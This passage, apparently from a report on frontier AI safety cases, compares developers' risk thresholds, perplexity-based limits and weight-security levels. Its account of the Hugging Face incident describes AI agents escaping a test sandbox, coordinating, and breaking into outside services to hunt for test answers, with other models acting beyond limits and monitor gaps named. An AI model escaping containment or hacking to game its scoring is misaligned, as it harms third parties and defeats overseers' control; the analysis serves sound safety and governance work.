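| Feakins and colleagues | Hazards, the setting, controls and the person who accepted the remaining risk | The assistant may misread a gauge, so an engineer must check it before closing a valve |
| Haddon-Cave | A short list of risks that operators help to maintain | Night staff have no second engineer to make that check |
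| Leveson | Ways for the whole system to cause harm, including when every part works | The assistant and an automatic pump both respond to low pressure, and together they burst a pipe |
| Greenblatt | Evidence for and against safety, incidents and gaps | Nobody has tested the assistant with a faulty gauge |

Other companies could use all of these entries without copying Wren's argument. A firm that makes software for gas pipelines could check whether its product and an automatic pump might both respond to the same reading, but it would still have to work out what would happen in its own network.

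Such databases would lose some of the links between evidence and conclusions. A search for Lockbox, the faulty hacking test, would again miss the record for Heron's internal use, which depends on it only indirectly. The operator could require developers to list hazards and evidence but make the argument graph optional. Developers could then argue in whatever form suited their system, but the software could trace indirect dependencies only where developers had filled in the graph.

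## Whether developers can agree on how safe is safe enough

Two developers could list the same hazards, run the same tests and file the results in the same format, and still disagree about whether to release a model. They might differ over which risks count, how to measure a model's abilities, how much risk is acceptable, or whether to judge a risk in absolute terms or against what people can already do without the model. Each developer now answers these questions for itself in its safety framework. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing frontier risks.

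### Thresholds for biological weapons

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 to comply with laws in places such as California and the EU. It overlaps with the *Preparedness Framework*, which is the company's own policy. The governance framework puts a model in the second of three tiers if the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's help with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches the third tier if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to equipment, it can make a biological threat with no human help.

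The *Preparedness Framework* calls its two levels High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model with High capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with Critical capability needs such safeguards during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards to require.

Four frameworks from 2025 show how much the wording varies: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, since replaced), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, and the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* by Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI.

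| Developer | Threshold, in simpler words | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables novices to create a known threat | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk |
| Anthropic (2025) | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them | Stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model |
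| Google DeepMind (2025) | Help for people with low or medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A governance body in the company must find the safety case adequate before general release |
| Meta (2025) | Significant help towards a catastrophe; above that, making possible one that existing tools do not | No release; above that, no further development |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025) | A yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk | Restricted release past the yellow line; suspension past the red one |

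OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds look nearly interchangeable, since both concern people with basic technical training. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold doesn't make clear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's "significantly help" doesn't specify a share either. Two careful reviewers could therefore apply the same threshold to the same results and disagree.

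### One model, two verdicts

Suppose an imaginary model, Curlew, answers questions about laboratory biology. Its developer recruits 300 volunteers who have taken a basic biology course and asks them to do a harmless task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. A hundred of them have textbooks and a 2021 search engine, and ten succeed. Another hundred have the best chatbot that anyone can already use for free, and 22 succeed. The last hundred have Curlew, and 24 succeed. (All these figures are invented.)

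Curlew has more than doubled the success rate compared with the tools of 2021, so OpenAI's reviewers would probably put it in the second tier and require safeguards. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a reviewer would ask whether people could already do the same thing with existing tools. They nearly could, with 22 successes to Curlew's 24, and the trial is too small to show that the difference is real. Curlew would therefore probably pass without extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's reviewers would also have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm each success would do before they could decide.

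None of these reviewers has made a mistake. A database could store the trial accurately and still show "threshold reached" in one record and "threshold not reached" in another. If it showed only the verdicts, readers would think the developers had tested two different models.

Cybersecurity has similar problems. As AI Lab Watch quotes it, OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by automating" attacks or the discovery of weaknesses. AI Lab Watch reads this as requiring automation, and worries that AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work. The cyber template that Heron's developer used instead bases its limit on how much a model improves a person's skill. On a strict reading of OpenAI's threshold, a model that tripled an amateur's output but automated nothing could stay below that threshold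 and still exceed the template's limit.

### Which risks count

OpenAI's governance framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI notes that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently, so even one company may use more than one definition, and a reader of its safety case would need to know which applies. The difference is larger between OpenAI's governance framework and Buhl and colleagues' sketch, which set a limit for events that kill at least a thousand people.

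Developers could probably agree on biological and cyber risks sooner than on others. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than tests before release. Its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory, apart from the part about AI improving itself. OpenAI also says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, which would rule out a public standard based on full evidence. A first agreement that left out these risks would be easier to reach, but it would not apply to most published safety arguments, which are about misaligned models.

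### How to measure ability

Developers who agree that a certain ability is too dangerous to release without safeguards can still disagree about what to do when tests are inconclusive. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

OpenAI first announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, its most capable model at the time, after assessing earlier models at High. It then gathered more evidence, and *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, designates Astra as the company's first Critical model. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Given the same test results, a developer that waits for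 positive proof would have rated Astra High between the two announcements.

The difference matters more as tests become harder to run. OpenAI decides in advance which scores might indicate a new tier, but it doesn't treat reaching them as proof. Its reviewers also look at red-teaming, expert opinion and the quality of the tests, then make what the company calls a "holistic judgment". This is sensible because tests are imperfect, but it means a competitor can't reproduce the decision from the scores.

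### How much risk is acceptable

A capability threshold specifies when a developer needs safeguards, but not when those safeguards are good enough. Astra's developer could reach the Critical level and still plan a release if it judged the remaining risk acceptable. Similarly, OpenAI's governance framework says the company does not release a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it gives no figure for those levels. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice, but the company still interprets those requirements itself.

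Suppose Curlew's developer adds filters and estimates that the model now creates an additional 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 5,000 people, or 0.05 expected deaths a year. A developer with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would release Curlew, and one with a limit of 1 in a million would not. Better evidence could not settle their disagreement, because both accept the estimate.

They might not even agree on what to compare the expected harm with. If Curlew also helps doctors and saves a hundred lives a year, its developer could say the benefit is two thousand times the expected harm. An opponent could reply that the people who would die in an attack never agreed to the trade, or that a mass killing does damage beyond the number of deaths. Under the York group's BIG argument, the developer would have to justify such a trade openly. That would still leave open who has the right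 to make the trade, and a company that profits from Curlew seems poorly suited to make it.

Safeguards also cost money, so each developer has a reason to set a limit it can afford to meet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. A rival without this monitoring could do about a fifth more work on the same machines.

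### Absolute risk or added risk

Meta's 2025 framework and OpenAI's 2021 baseline represent two answers to the old risk-management question of whether a developer should be responsible for the whole danger or only for what its product adds.

The argument for counting only added risk is that withholding a model does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. If Curlew's developer cancelled it, novices would use the free chatbot, and 22 in a hundred would succeed instead of 24. People would lose Curlew's benefits for very little gain in safety.

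But each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so small increases add up across developers just as they do across updates to one model, even though every developer can truthfully say that it added very little. A fixed baseline prevents this, but once several freely available models far exceed the 2021 baseline, every new model will exceed it too, and the threshold will no longer separate more dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

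Curlew's trial also shows why developers might want an agreement. Withdrawing Curlew alone reduces the success rate by two points. If every developer withdrew its comparable models, the rate would fall by fourteen points, back to 10%. A company that withdraws its model alone will also lose customers to the others. Open-weight models can't be withdrawn this way, since nobody can recall the copies.

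OpenAI's policy allows it to change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little risk.

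Developers who adopt such clauses are being honest about the pressure they face, but the clauses also make an agreement fragile. Suppose the developers of Heron and Plover may each relax their rules if the other does. One careless release, or even a false rumour of one, could then lead both to loosen their rules. A shared database would help a little, because Plover's developer could check which safeguards Heron has before deciding that Heron's developer has dropped them.

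### Standards for assessing models

The Appia Foundation is the most advanced attempt to write common rules, though it may not address the hardest question. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 17 June with thirteen initial members. They include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft; industrial companies such as Siemens and Mitsubishi Electric; the payments company Mastercard; and Nemko and Armilla AI, which work in testing and insurance. The list did not include Anthropic, Meta or any Chinese developer.

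Appia's specifications have one layer of requirements and guidance and another of the criteria assessors need to check compliance. They are modular, so each company is assessed only on the parts that fit its role. When a model's developer shows that it meets a module, its customers can reuse the evidence. When the foundation launched, it had a white paper describing this plan but not yet the specifications themselves.

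Wren, the twelve-person firm that makes an assistant for water engineers, could use such a scheme to show that somebody had tested the underlying model properly. Insurers might like it too, since Armilla AI's chief executive says that AI systems become easier to insure when assessors can check them against shared criteria. An insurer that charges more when the evidence is weak would also give developers a reason to improve their evidence.

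Appia builds on standards that already exist. OpenAI takes part in the main international committee on AI standards, which the standards bodies ISO and IEC run jointly, and in a consortium led by NIST. Its governance framework also draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, including how they assess risk. Under that standard, each organisation chooses its own criteria for which risks to accept, so two developers could both be certified and have risk limits a hundred times apart. Committees like these are good at agreeing on definitions and procedures, which would remove some of the disagreement about measurement, but they have much less authority to decide how many deaths a year are acceptable.

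### OpenAI's proposals in September

In September 2026 OpenAI began asking for agreement on limits as well as methods. On 9 September Lehane called for international standards on measuring capabilities, managing risk and "determining when and how development should slow or stop". He wanted mandatory national rules in the United States that would apply only to the handful of laboratories building the most capable systems. He also wanted industry standards that developers could start writing at once, with or without government support.

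Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed a mechanism to make national and international frontier standards compatible, along with common measurements and ways to report incidents. Starting with measurement makes sense because governments need shared units of measurement before they can set a common limit, and they may agree on the units even if they can't yet agree on the limit.

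At the end of the month, technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence" at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories. They agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and board scrutiny, and the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Auditors need a standard to audit against, and under a voluntary accord that standard is likely to be each company's own framework.

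### A common limit based on perplexity

OpenAI made its most specific proposal in November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare models by their perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. He published OpenAI's own scores to start the process.

A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The evaluator records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averages over all *N* tokens:

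*log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)*

A lower score means better prediction. If a model gives the right token a probability of one half every time, its log-perplexity is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2, so it is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. If the scores use natural logarithms, going from 0.70 to 0.68 raises the typical probability a model gives the right token from only about 49.7% to 50.7%. Small differences in how developers measure would therefore matter a lot.

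Models may also cross the range quickly, leaving little time to negotiate an international agreement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's scores for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI eleven months at the old rate, but would take less than seven weeks at the new one.

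Pachocki wants developers to commit to a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. By the time anyone first uses models beyond this limit, he also wants developers to have agreed how to evaluate them and how to red-team their safety cases.

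On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the first should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI argues that only shared rules would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and says that its own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

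### What perplexity can show

Perplexity has advantages as a shared measure because it gives one number for any language model and doesn't saturate the way a set of exam questions does. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around.

Companies' losses per token are hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 160. The model that splits the passage into 200 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, and the one that splits it into 320 has a loss of 0.50, so only one of them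 would cross a limit of 0.70. Dividing by characters instead gives both models 0.16. OpenAI employees replied, correctly, that such adjustments are easy. Davidmanheim objects that the other companies should not have to explain why a proposed common rule needs adjusting before it is fair to them.

Models also have to be tested on the same text, and none of them can have seen it in training. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, which competitors can't use. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that recent models train more on code, so a test on code might exaggerate their progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that testing on code, web pages or other material made little difference, at least for open-weight models.

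A more serious limitation is that the score describes a model before post-training, the stage in which developers teach it to reason, use tools and follow instructions. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity would have missed nearly all of the large improvement between them.

Ivanov estimated the gap from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear regression that uses a model's log-perplexity and release date to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) as the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If that ratio held everywhere, two years under a cap would bring about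 as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold for the leading closed models, particularly if a cap pushed companies to put all their effort into post-training.

Developers could also cheat by worsening a model's perplexity score without making it much less capable. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it would be easy to worsen the score while barely reducing the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would work, but considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives. Stein-Perlman also objects more broadly that a cap on models does not stop research. A company could keep discovering better training methods during a pause and then advance rapidly when it ended.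 He would rather cap computing power.

For a safety case, perplexity's most important limitation is that it doesn't measure any particular danger or safeguard. Curlew's score is the same with its filters on or off, because the score measures only the underlying model. The score also doesn't show how many novices would succeed at the laboratory task. Perplexity could still help determine when a safety case is required. Developers might agree that any model below a certain score needs a complete safety case, with outside review, before the developer's own staff may use it. They would still have to agree on what makes a safety case acceptable.

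On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called instead for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Both companies want to slow down in some circumstances, but they measure the slowing in different units. Mowshowitz, who wants every developer to publish perplexity scores, complains that Anthropic prefers tests of capability but has not named a specific alternative.

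### Declarations by governments

International declarations have so far not set numerical limits on risk. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

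The British prime minister's office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The compact, which is still only a plan, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could give developers a reason to adopt a common threshold, since a checker needs one.

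### Antitrust law

Competition law gives American developers a reason to be careful about any agreement. It forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and a promise by the largest AI companies not to release models above a certain level could look like such an agreement, even if their motive was safety.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on this theory. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that the subscribers cited public support from the companies' leaders for slowing AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety, and Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. A lawsuit doesn't establish what the law is until a court rules, but a company's lawyers may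 well advise against further talks in the meantime.

The US Chamber of Commerce put the question to antitrust experts and published their answers in November as *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption and welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption broad enough to protect talks about pausing might also protect talks about prices, or let the largest companies write rules that firms like Wren could not afford to follow. Regulators could use guidance to tell companies which conversations are legally safe without changing the law, though guidance would protect companies less than an exemption if a private plaintiff sued.

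The risk probably depends on what the developers agree to. Agreeing on how to score the Curlew trial carries the least risk, because it restricts nobody's products. Agreeing on a common limit that each company may adopt or ignore is riskier, and jointly promising to delay releases is riskier still. If a government set the limit, the companies would not need to agree on one. That may be the strongest practical argument for Lehane's mandatory rules, and it may also count against the standards body that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning without government oversight. A shared database would also need its own rules, such as keeping release dates and prices out of the records until they are public.

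### The same evidence for everyone

Developers could run a small trial to find out how much they disagree about what is safe enough. Five of them could each lend a review team, and an independent body could give every team the same ten safety cases with the companies' names removed. Each team would decide twice whether to accept each case, first using its own company's framework and then using a single common threshold. The threshold would have to state the baseline, the share of novices and the acceptable yearly risk, because vague wording on those points lets Curlew pass and fail at once.

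If the teams disagreed under their own frameworks but agreed under the common one, the developers' dispute would be about the limit, and negotiators could concentrate on that. If the teams still disagreed under the common framework, they would be interpreting the evidence differently, and a common limit would achieve little until they had better tests. Ten cases would be enough for a rough answer. Five teams that accepted or rejected cases at random would all agree on about one case in sixteen, so unanimity on eight of the ten would be very unlikely by chance.

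No group of developers is publicly known to have tried this. It would also leave out the most commercially important part, because a developer loses nothing by rejecting an imaginary model or a competitor's. In a harder version, each developer would include its next model and promise, before seeing any results, to hold back any model that most of the teams rejected. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed work on their own models in 2026, so they are willing to stop when their own staff are worried, but neither has yet agreed to stop because a competitor's reviewers are worried.

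## Whether developers can agree on security standards

Holding a model back reduces risk only while the developer keeps control of it. If somebody stole Heron 2.0, the imaginary chatbot that is good at hacking, the thief could run it without the filter that its safety case relies on. Heron 2.0 could also do harm from inside the company, by reaching systems outside its test environment. Its safety case therefore needs claims about theft and about containment:

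```text
Heron 2.0 adds no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks
├─ Customers cannot get dangerous help from it
│  ├─ The filter blocks most dangerous requests
│  └─ Staff find and ban people who keep trying
├─ Nobody can run it without these safeguards
│  ├─ Outsiders cannot steal the weights
│  └─ Employees cannot copy the weights
└─ It cannot reach systems that it should not
   ├─ The sandbox keeps it off the internet
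   └─ If the sandbox fails, staff stop it in time
```

The weights are the learned numbers that encode a model's abilities. If a thief copies them, the top claim will be false even if the filter and the bans work exactly as the developer described. The research organisation RAND (2024) points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief needs little else to use the model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND put the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

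A rough formula shows how much the filter depends on the locks. Let *q* be the chance that somebody steals the weights, *r₁* the yearly chance of a serious attack with the safeguards and *r₂* the chance without them:

*risk = (1 − q) × r₁ + q × r₂*

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being stolen, and its chance of causing harm is 0.1% if its safeguards stay in place and 5% if it is stolen and run without them. The overall risk of harm is then 0.59%. A perfect filter would reduce it only to 0.5%, while halving the chance of theft would reduce it to about 0.35%. An inability argument depends less on security, because a thief would get a model that can't do much harm. The developer still has to consider what capabilities further training could add.

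### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. Each security level (SL) describes a system that can probably stop one of these groups. The last column of the table below lists similar measures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Who they might be | Similar measures at OpenAI |
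|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, or hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Individual hackers; skilled groups with other priorities | Encryption in transit, detailed access logs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, staff screening |
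| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-level institutions | Many intelligence agencies | Limits on the rate of access, though RAND wants hardware to enforce them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | A major power that badly wants this model | None stated |

OpenAI does not name a RAND level. It says its security programme follows ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and that outside auditors check its controls. Some of its measures belong to SL3, but a system reaches SL3 only with all the measures for SL1 through SL3, so readers can't place OpenAI on the scale.

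Google DeepMind's 2025 framework refers directly to RAND's security levels. Anthropic's 2025 policy used its own scale, whose third level covered criminal groups and ordinary employees but not sophisticated insiders. That made it close but not identical to RAND's SL3. Scales like these can be matched because they are defined by the attackers they cover, but OpenAI's risk tiers measure what a model can do, so they can't be converted.

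Public commitments may also differ from practice. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said that companies' current security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", and that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. To meet RAND's SL2 or any higher level, developers must keep weights only on servers.

Developers could probably agree on the lower security levels. They all have a commercial reason to protect their weights, and RAND's experts agreed much more about what weaker attackers can do than about what states can. The top level is harder, since RAND doubted, according to SecurityWeek, that current methods could secure future models that have to interact with the internet. RAND calls its lists of measures "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

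Other groups are trying to turn the top level into a standard. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes prototypes by the SL5 Task Force, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* presents a first revision of the requirements. Even if the weights were perfectly protected, a rival with enough computers could build a similar model from stolen ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to these ideas, some of which an employee could pass on in a short conversation.

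### The break-in at Hugging Face

RAND wrote its security levels to prevent the theft of model weights, but the best-known security failure of 2026 was of a different kind. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with their safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents, most of them running on an unreleased research model, got online and shared what they found. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers, to look for answers to the test. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

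Most of the agents already had the right answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had found those answers. It did not, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

Hugging Face noticed the incident before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and no sign of tampering with public models. OpenAI's own alert came three days later, and it took another day to connect the two events.

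The incident disproved the containment claim that the sandbox would keep the model off the internet. OpenAI had evidence for that claim from testing the sandbox, but the agents combined flaws that nobody knew about. The backup claim, that staff would stop the model in time, also failed. OpenAI's monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. One team had seen agents exchanging messages and going online in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

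OpenAI's framework already listed sandboxing with "restricted egress by default", meaning limits on outgoing connections. That statement could have been true throughout the break-in, but a safety case needs to claim that the sandbox will contain the model.

### What OpenAI changed by October

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced stronger isolation, designed so that a single breach would not be enough to give a model internet access. OpenAI also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

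The company also began rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

Despite the August changes, a model in training got online again on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to 程 (2026), in *OpenAI开始断网训练最强模型*. OpenAI then replaced live internet access in frontier training with a stored collection of web pages. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, OpenAI describes using its strongest models to attack the new defences. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet, and ways for supposedly isolated agents to communicate.

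KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models after tightening its controls. It is much better for a company's own testers to find flaws in such controls than for Hugging Face to find them. But when testers have found several ways for a model to get past the controls, there is reason to suspect more, so a safety case should state how long the testers have gone without finding another.

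Congress may require large developers to have a technical means of throttling their systems. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, two representatives introduced a bill with this requirement, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face incident as an example.

### How a shared record could have helped

Other organisations had the same problem. 程 reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 got into a real website during a test in July and changed the site's database. In August AISI reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken 19 unauthorised actions online in ten test runs. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had seen its models act beyond the intended limits, so a containment claim has to cover assessors' computers as well as the developer's.

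Anthropic searched its old transcripts after hearing about OpenAI's incident and found break-ins of its own. A shared database could have made such searches routine by flagging every record with a containment claim like OpenAI's. The most useful warnings were "our monitors do not cover tests" and "agents that find a way out may tell each other", and neither contained anything that would help an attacker.

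At the time, Helen Toner, who heads a security research centre at Georgetown University, asked OpenAI to share far more "so we can learn from it" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). OpenAI published its full technical report about five weeks after admitting its part in the incident. A database might have shortened that wait, but it could not have warned anyone in May, when OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what their staff had seen.

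### Checking a defence without publishing it

Other parts of a security argument need secrecy. A thief would gladly pay for a document that stated which machines hold Heron 2.0's weights, who can approve access and how long an alarm takes to reach a guard. RAND accepts that companies can't responsibly share all of this. Heron's developer could put one of three things in the public record instead (the entries are invented):

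| Public entry | What a reader could verify | What the reader would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| "Certified under ISO 27001" | That the certificate is genuine and current, and what the standard requires | That the standard covers this danger |
| "SL3 against theft" | Which attackers the developer claims it can stop, and whether Plover's developer claims the same | The developer's whole assessment |
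| "Government inspectors spent three weeks on site and accepted SL3" | Who inspected, when and for how long | The inspectors' skill and independence |

A certificate is the easiest entry to check but may be the least informative. Before July, OpenAI's framework already listed ISO 27001 certification and outside audits, but neither ensured the sandbox would hold. A company can manage information security well in general and still overlook a route out of one research environment.

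A stated security level is more specific and reveals little to an attacker, although a developer that admits to being at SL1 might attract thieves. But outsiders would struggle to disprove the claim. Several of RAND's experts said that the public never hears of the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states, so ten years without a reported theft would be weak evidence for SL5.

Confidential inspection is the only one of these that lets somebody independent test the security directly. Its result is no longer valid once the developer reorganises its network, and readers can't tell whether the inspector was thorough or lenient. The best public entry would probably combine a stated security level with the inspector's name, the date and the changes that would require a new inspection. It would also need a separate statement about containment, such as "the sandbox has held for 1,000 hours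 against attacks by Heron 2.0 itself", because security that keeps thieves out may not keep a model in.

### Models that anyone can download

The claim that nobody can run a model without safeguards is false for an open-weight model from the day of its release. RAND excludes such models because protecting one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another. Security still matters before release, while the developer can decide to keep the model private. After release, users need to know that nobody has tampered with the copy they download.

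The developer would have to argue in the record that the model is safe enough even if someone removes its refusals and trains it further. The developer could support this with tests on versions it had deliberately trained to be dangerous. It could also argue that the model adds little to what people can already do with other models, but that argument would depend heavily on the choice of baseline.

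Nobody can recall copies of open weights, so either argument has to hold for longer than the argument for a hosted model, and the developer's tests need a margin for the better tools attackers may have years later. NTIA, a US government agency, notes that open weights also make misuse harder to monitor. It adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work. A developer might therefore have a somewhat stronger case for a huge model than for an equally capable one that runs on a laptop.

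With an open-weight model, containment becomes the user's job. Wren, the twelve-person firm that adapts one for water engineers, would need to show that its assistant can't reach pumps it has no permission to control. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the hacking skills of its July agents, and Wren has far fewer people than OpenAI to build a sandbox.

### An attack on dummy weights

Developers could find out whether they mean the same thing by "SL3" by having one independent team test all their defences. Each company would use its real defences to protect a worthless file as large as its model's weights. The team would try to steal the file with the money and skills of a criminal syndicate and the access of an ordinary employee. To test containment, it would run the same capable model in every company's sandbox and see whether the model reached a harmless target outside. The team would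 describe the flaws only to the company concerned and publish the budget, the number of attempts and the result.

If the team stole one company's file and failed at another that also claimed SL3, the two companies would have agreed only on the label. A few failed attempts would be weak evidence of good security. After ten independent failures, the team's success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence, so the team would have to keep trying for months or use AI agents to make many more attempts.

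No private team could convincingly imitate the attackers that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop. A government's hackers could, if a developer let them in, but American and Chinese developers are unlikely to accept a test by the other country's intelligence services. An agreement on the top levels would therefore need either separate national assessors who trust each other's results or a way to test these defences without a state's help.

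## Whether outside review would catch bad arguments

A confidential inspection of Heron 2.0's defences is useful only if the inspector would notice a weak one, and the same is true for every other part of a safety case. Supporters of a public database expect outsiders to notice bad arguments, and supporters of confidential files expect regulators to. Critics of a common form think a good reviewer doesn't need one. If reviewers can't reliably tell good safety cases from bad ones, it matters much less where developers file them or in what format.

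In the usual process, as Buhl and colleagues describe it, the developer writes the safety case, someone inside or outside the company reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides.

### What a reviewer has to check

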